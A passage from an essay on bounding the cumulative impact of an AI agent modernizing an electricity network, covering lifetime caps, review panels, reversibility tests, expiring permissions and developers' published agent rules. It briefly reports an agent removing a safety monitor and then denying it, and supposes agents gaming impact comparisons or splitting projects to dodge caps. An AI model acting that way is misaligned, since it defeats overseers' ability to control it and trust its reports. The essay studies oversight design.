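A running total includes only the effects the engineers noticed at each step, so it permanently omits any they missed. Comparing the whole network with a fixed baseline at every checkpoint gives them another chance to find those effects. The comparison can also show damage that no single step caused, such as a failure when two new control programs that are harmless separately run together.

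A fixed baseline can give an agent a reason to undo good work only if the comparison affects the agent's score. If the engineers use the comparison only to inform the board, the agent can't reduce a penalty by cutting power to a town that would have lost it without the agent. An agent that wants the board's approval might still try to make the comparison look good, so inspectors would have to collect the data themselves.

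The comparison gets harder every year. By the tenth year, nobody can say with confidence what the network would have looked like without the project, because prices, technology and demand have all changed too. The engineers could leave a few typical districts on the old system for comparison. If trained operators leave the rebuilt districts at 8 percent a year and the untouched ones at 2 percent, the project is probably responsible for most of the difference. The drawback is that people in the untouched districts would have to wait years for a better network, which might be unpopular.

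### A lifetime cap and the return of human values

A running total tells the board when to stop and think. A lifetime cap is a limit that nobody on the project can raise. If B is the budget for each step and C is the cap, then after k steps

cumulative impact ≤ the smaller of kB and C

so the bound stops growing however long the project lasts. Of all the changes, this is the only one that puts a firm ceiling on the total, assuming the impact measure is accurate.

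Choosing C is hard because the agent needs 180 units to finish the electricity project. A cap of 60 on all impact would end the work after 66 steps, with a third of it done and only 26.4 units of drift. A cap of 180 would let the agent finish, but it would not stop the agent before the drift became irreversible at step 150. The agent would have used only 135 units by then.

Christiano's objection that the amount of change may not separate good futures from bad ones also applies to a cap on the total. The cap must either forbid the large goal or count only the unwanted change, and a physical description of the network isn't enough to tell which change is unwanted.

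The engineers could list the wanted changes at the start, such as new software in every town and new lines in certain valleys, and count everything else against the cap. Leaving something off this list is fairly safe, because the agent then stops too early and someone notices. Making an entry too broad is much worse. If the finance ministry added "lower staffing costs" to the project's aims, each operator's departure would count as a wanted change, and the unwanted total could be close to zero at step 150.

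Alternatively, people could sort the changes after each step. They could then respond to effects nobody foresaw, but their idea of what is normal may shift as the network changes. Having the agent do the sorting would save work, but it would need a good understanding of what people value. If the designers trusted it to have that understanding, they would have had less reason to limit its impact.

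So a useful cap again requires information about human values, but less than a complete account of everything people care about, because the engineers have to describe only what one project is for. This seems a reasonable compromise for an electricity network. It would probably achieve very little for a goal such as "make the country more prosperous", where almost any change might count as wanted.

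### Irish bogs and the splitting of projects

European environmental law had a similar problem. A 1985 directive required an assessment before authorities approved projects likely to have significant effects on the environment. For many types of project, each country could set a size below which no assessment was needed. Ireland's thresholds included 50 hectares for peat extraction and 70 hectares over three years for planting new forests.

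In September 1999, the European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland in case C-392/96, which the European Commission had brought. Ireland had set its assessment thresholds by size alone, without considering a project's location or its combined effects with other projects. Machines had made small-scale peat extraction far more intensive, and valuable areas of bog were steadily disappearing, but no peat project had undergone an assessment. Several developers could plant forests next to one another, each staying under 70 hectares, without anyone assessing the combined result. The court held that a country that uses thresholds must make sure people can't get around the law by splitting projects.

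The current EU directive, adopted in 2011 and amended in 2014, requires authorities to consider how a project's effects add to those of other existing or approved projects.

The forest case is similar to Armstrong and Levinstein's series of low-impact AIs because the developers didn't need to coordinate or intend any harm. It also shows how a lifetime cap could be avoided. If the cap applies to the project, the ministry can close the project at step 70 and open another with a new cap, or give the second half to a different agent. To prevent this, the cap would have to apply to the electricity network itself and count changes by every agent that works on it.

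But the European rule is weaker than a cap, because an authority can assess the combined effects, find them serious and still give permission. The rule also covers existing and approved projects but doesn't mention ones that are only planned, so the first project in a series may look harmless. The electricity board can do better, because it knows from the start that there will be 200 steps. The law also doesn't provide a neutral measure of impact. People still have to judge which effects are "significant", much as the engineers have to judge which changes are unwanted.

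### Reviewers who did not approve the steps

The board could invite an outside panel to review the whole project every 25 steps. At its first review, the panel would see all 10 units of drift at once, whereas the board saw 0.4 at each checkpoint. The panel would have no earlier approvals to defend. It could compare the current network with the original plan and ask whether it would have approved the entire change as a single proposal.

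Suppose each panel has an even chance of recognizing the drift as a serious problem. Five panels meet before step 150, so if their chances are independent, there is about a 97 percent chance that at least one recognizes it. If there is instead a 1 in 5 chance that no panel could recognize this kind of harm, the figure falls to 79 percent, even though each panel's overall chance is still even. The panels should therefore include people with different training, such as retired operators as well as software engineers.

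The panel's independence is hard to maintain. The few people who understand the network may all have worked on it, and a panel that relies on the agent's records will tend to see only what the agent recorded. The panel also needs the power to suspend the project, since the board may file the panel's report without acting on it. If work stopped during each review, seven one-month reviews would add about seven months to a project of almost 17 years, which is a smaller burden than most of the other safeguards impose.

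### Steps that someone can undo

A reversibility rule would require the agent to show, before each step, how it or someone else could undo that step. Software updates would usually pass if engineers kept the old version. Demolishing a control room would need special permission.

A project made of 150 reversible steps may not be reversible as a whole. Later steps depend on earlier ones, so restoring the original network could mean undoing all 150. If each reversal works 99 percent of the time and failures are independent, the chance that all of them work is only about 22 percent. The people who know how to reverse the steps may also have left.

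Reversible effects can also become irreversible over time. Replacing a manual switch is easy to undo while the manufacturer still sells the old type, but much harder five years later. If the engineers assess each effect only once, Mohammadi's running total of irreversible effects can end up too low. They would need to recheck old entries and add any effects that had since become permanent.

The best way to show that changes can be reversed is to reverse some of them. The engineers could return one region to its old system every year and record how long it takes. If this takes two days in the first year and six weeks in the fifth, the country is losing its ability to go back, even if each step looked reversible. The tests would interrupt work and might cause outages, and keeping the old equipment ready would cost money. The rule would also forbid any valuable but permanent step unless the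 board made an exception.

### Permission that runs out

An agent's permission can also expire after a set time. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI suggested that agents could periodically pause until a human reviewed and reauthorized them.

In the basic loop, the agent stops after each step, so its permission in effect expires. But the board can weaken this limit by giving standing permission for routine work, as users of coding agents do when they choose "don't ask again". An expiry date would make such permission temporary. Permission to install software in any town, for example, might last for 25 steps, after which someone would have to make the case for it again. If everyone forgot, the work would stop instead of continuing as it would under a standing permission.

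An expiry date helps when nobody is paying attention, but it gives the board no guidance on what to look for. People who approve nearly everything will probably renew nearly everything too. The expiry date would work better if each renewal required a statement of the running total and the latest reversal test result.

The electricity must stay on if the agent's permission lapses. The engineers would need separate permissions for changing the network and for operating it, so that the agent could keep supply and demand in balance while the board decided about the next changes. But a country that has lost its manual operators couldn't safely let the operating permission lapse, and renewing it would become a formality. A good test of how dependent the country has become is whether the board could actually refuse to renew it.

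### Budgets that grow with a good record

The board could also start with very small steps and allow larger ones as it came to trust the agent. In *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment*, Barnett similarly suggested training an AI with an impact penalty at first and phasing it out as developers became more confident in the system. Relaxing the limits this way would make the safeguards less burdensome over time and give the agent's developers a reason to prevent small failures.

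A clean record proves little. If an agent completes n independent steps without causing serious harm, the usual statistical rule gives 95 percent confidence that its rate of serious harm is below about 3/n. After 75 clean steps, the board could rule out only rates above about 4 percent. To rule out rates above 1 in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 clean steps, but the whole project has 200. Evidence from other projects could help, but only if the agent and the work were similar.

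A record of small steps also says little about large ones, because a larger budget makes new plans possible.

Drift makes this worse, because every step before the alarm looks clean. If the board rewards each clean report by raising the next budget by 1 percent, and the work and drift in each step grow at the same rate, the drift reaches 60 units at step 93 instead of step 150. The project would also finish sooner, after 111 steps, so the damage would still come when about three-quarters of the work was done. But the board would have only 92 chances to prevent it instead of 149, because it trusted the agent with larger steps after each clean report.

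The board would do better to base increases on evidence about the total, such as a successful return to manual operation in one region. Waiting for such evidence would slow the early work, so people would have to wait longer for the new network.

### What developers' rules require

AI developers now publish rules for their agents that resemble parts of this scheme. The closest match is in OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version requires an agreed "scope of autonomy" for work with real-world effects. The scope covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must pause for approval. It can also include a maximum cost and a deadline. Every scope must have a shutdown timer, and when the timer runs out, the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope.

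In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an agent to arrange a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the agent proposes a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and asks whether these limits are right. If the agent needs more, it has to ask again. Any other agents it uses must work within the same scope and obey an order to stop.

This is very similar to a step with a budget and a checkpoint, and it includes permission that expires, but it has no running total. If the user approves a $4,000 trip every month, the agent can spend $48,000 in a year without exceeding any scope, and the rule doesn't require the agent to mention the yearly figure. For money, this is easy to fix, since the software could add up past spending and show the total with each new request. Adding up a gradual loss of skills or independence would be much harder.

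OpenAI also wanted agents to prefer actions that are easy to reverse, and to prepare for irreversible ones by making backups, doing trial runs and recording how to undo the work. For example, an agent asked to clean up an inbox should offer to archive old promotional emails instead of deleting them. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a model should weigh such considerations against finishing the task quickly and effectively. They therefore inform the judgment about each action but don't set a limit.

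OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report comparing the new version with August's, explains that the principle on side effects moved from the "root" level, which nobody can override, to the "user" level, so users can now set it aside with a clear instruction. The agent needs "explicit and specific" permission for side effects that burden the user much more than the request naturally implies, or that harm other people beyond what social norms accept.

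The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regretted the demotion, but reported an assessment from Anthropic's model Opus that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. This assessment has some merit, because users could already agree to side effects as part of a scope. The demotion matters more for people outside the agreement. In the electricity project, for example, the ministry could explicitly permit a change whose harms fall on a small town.

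The new wording also separates wanted from unwanted impact, as a lifetime cap would have to. An effect needs special permission if it goes well beyond what the request implies, and the model has to judge what the request implies. A model could reasonably decide that closing one manual control room is a natural part of modernizing a network, and decide the same about each of the next 50.

Other changes strengthen the checkpoints. According to 日本時事新聞, a new root-level principle requires the model to cooperate when authorized people monitor, correct, replace or stop it, and forbids it to hide relevant information from them. Mowshowitz notes a new rule against getting around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly. These rules should help a board once it has decided to stop, but Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's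 announcement, mentions no running total that would help the board make that decision.

Anthropic's guidance for its models is less rule-based. The January 2026 version, *Claude's Constitution*, puts a high priority on not undermining human oversight. Anthropic asks Claude to take special care before potentially destructive actions, because mistakes can spread further when it works on its own, and considers the moment before such an action the best time to pause and get human confirmation. To avoid long waits, Claude can make its choices clear and reversible and keep working. This is sensible advice about single actions, but it sets no impact budget and doesn't require a cumulative count, so Claude would have little reason to pause during a long series of mild, apparently reversible changes.

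Written rules also don't guarantee how an agent will behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that a week before the Spec was updated, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. An important count should therefore be kept in software that the agent can't change. OpenAI took a step toward this in 2025 by recommending a standard format for scopes, so that the platform running the agent could enforce and audit them.

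Some newer products have checks of this kind outside the model. Since November 2026, an OpenAI shopping agent has needed its user's approval before it pays. According to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the user reviews the seller, items, price and card, then confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. These details all concern a single purchase.

The agent that does the shopping is one of OpenAI's "dots", which *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes as always-on agents with ongoing responsibilities. Users can set their own rules for a dot, and a separate check runs before it acts. Unlike the electricity project, which ends at step 200, an ongoing responsibility has no final step, so even small drifts in each approved action could eventually add up to more than any fixed level.
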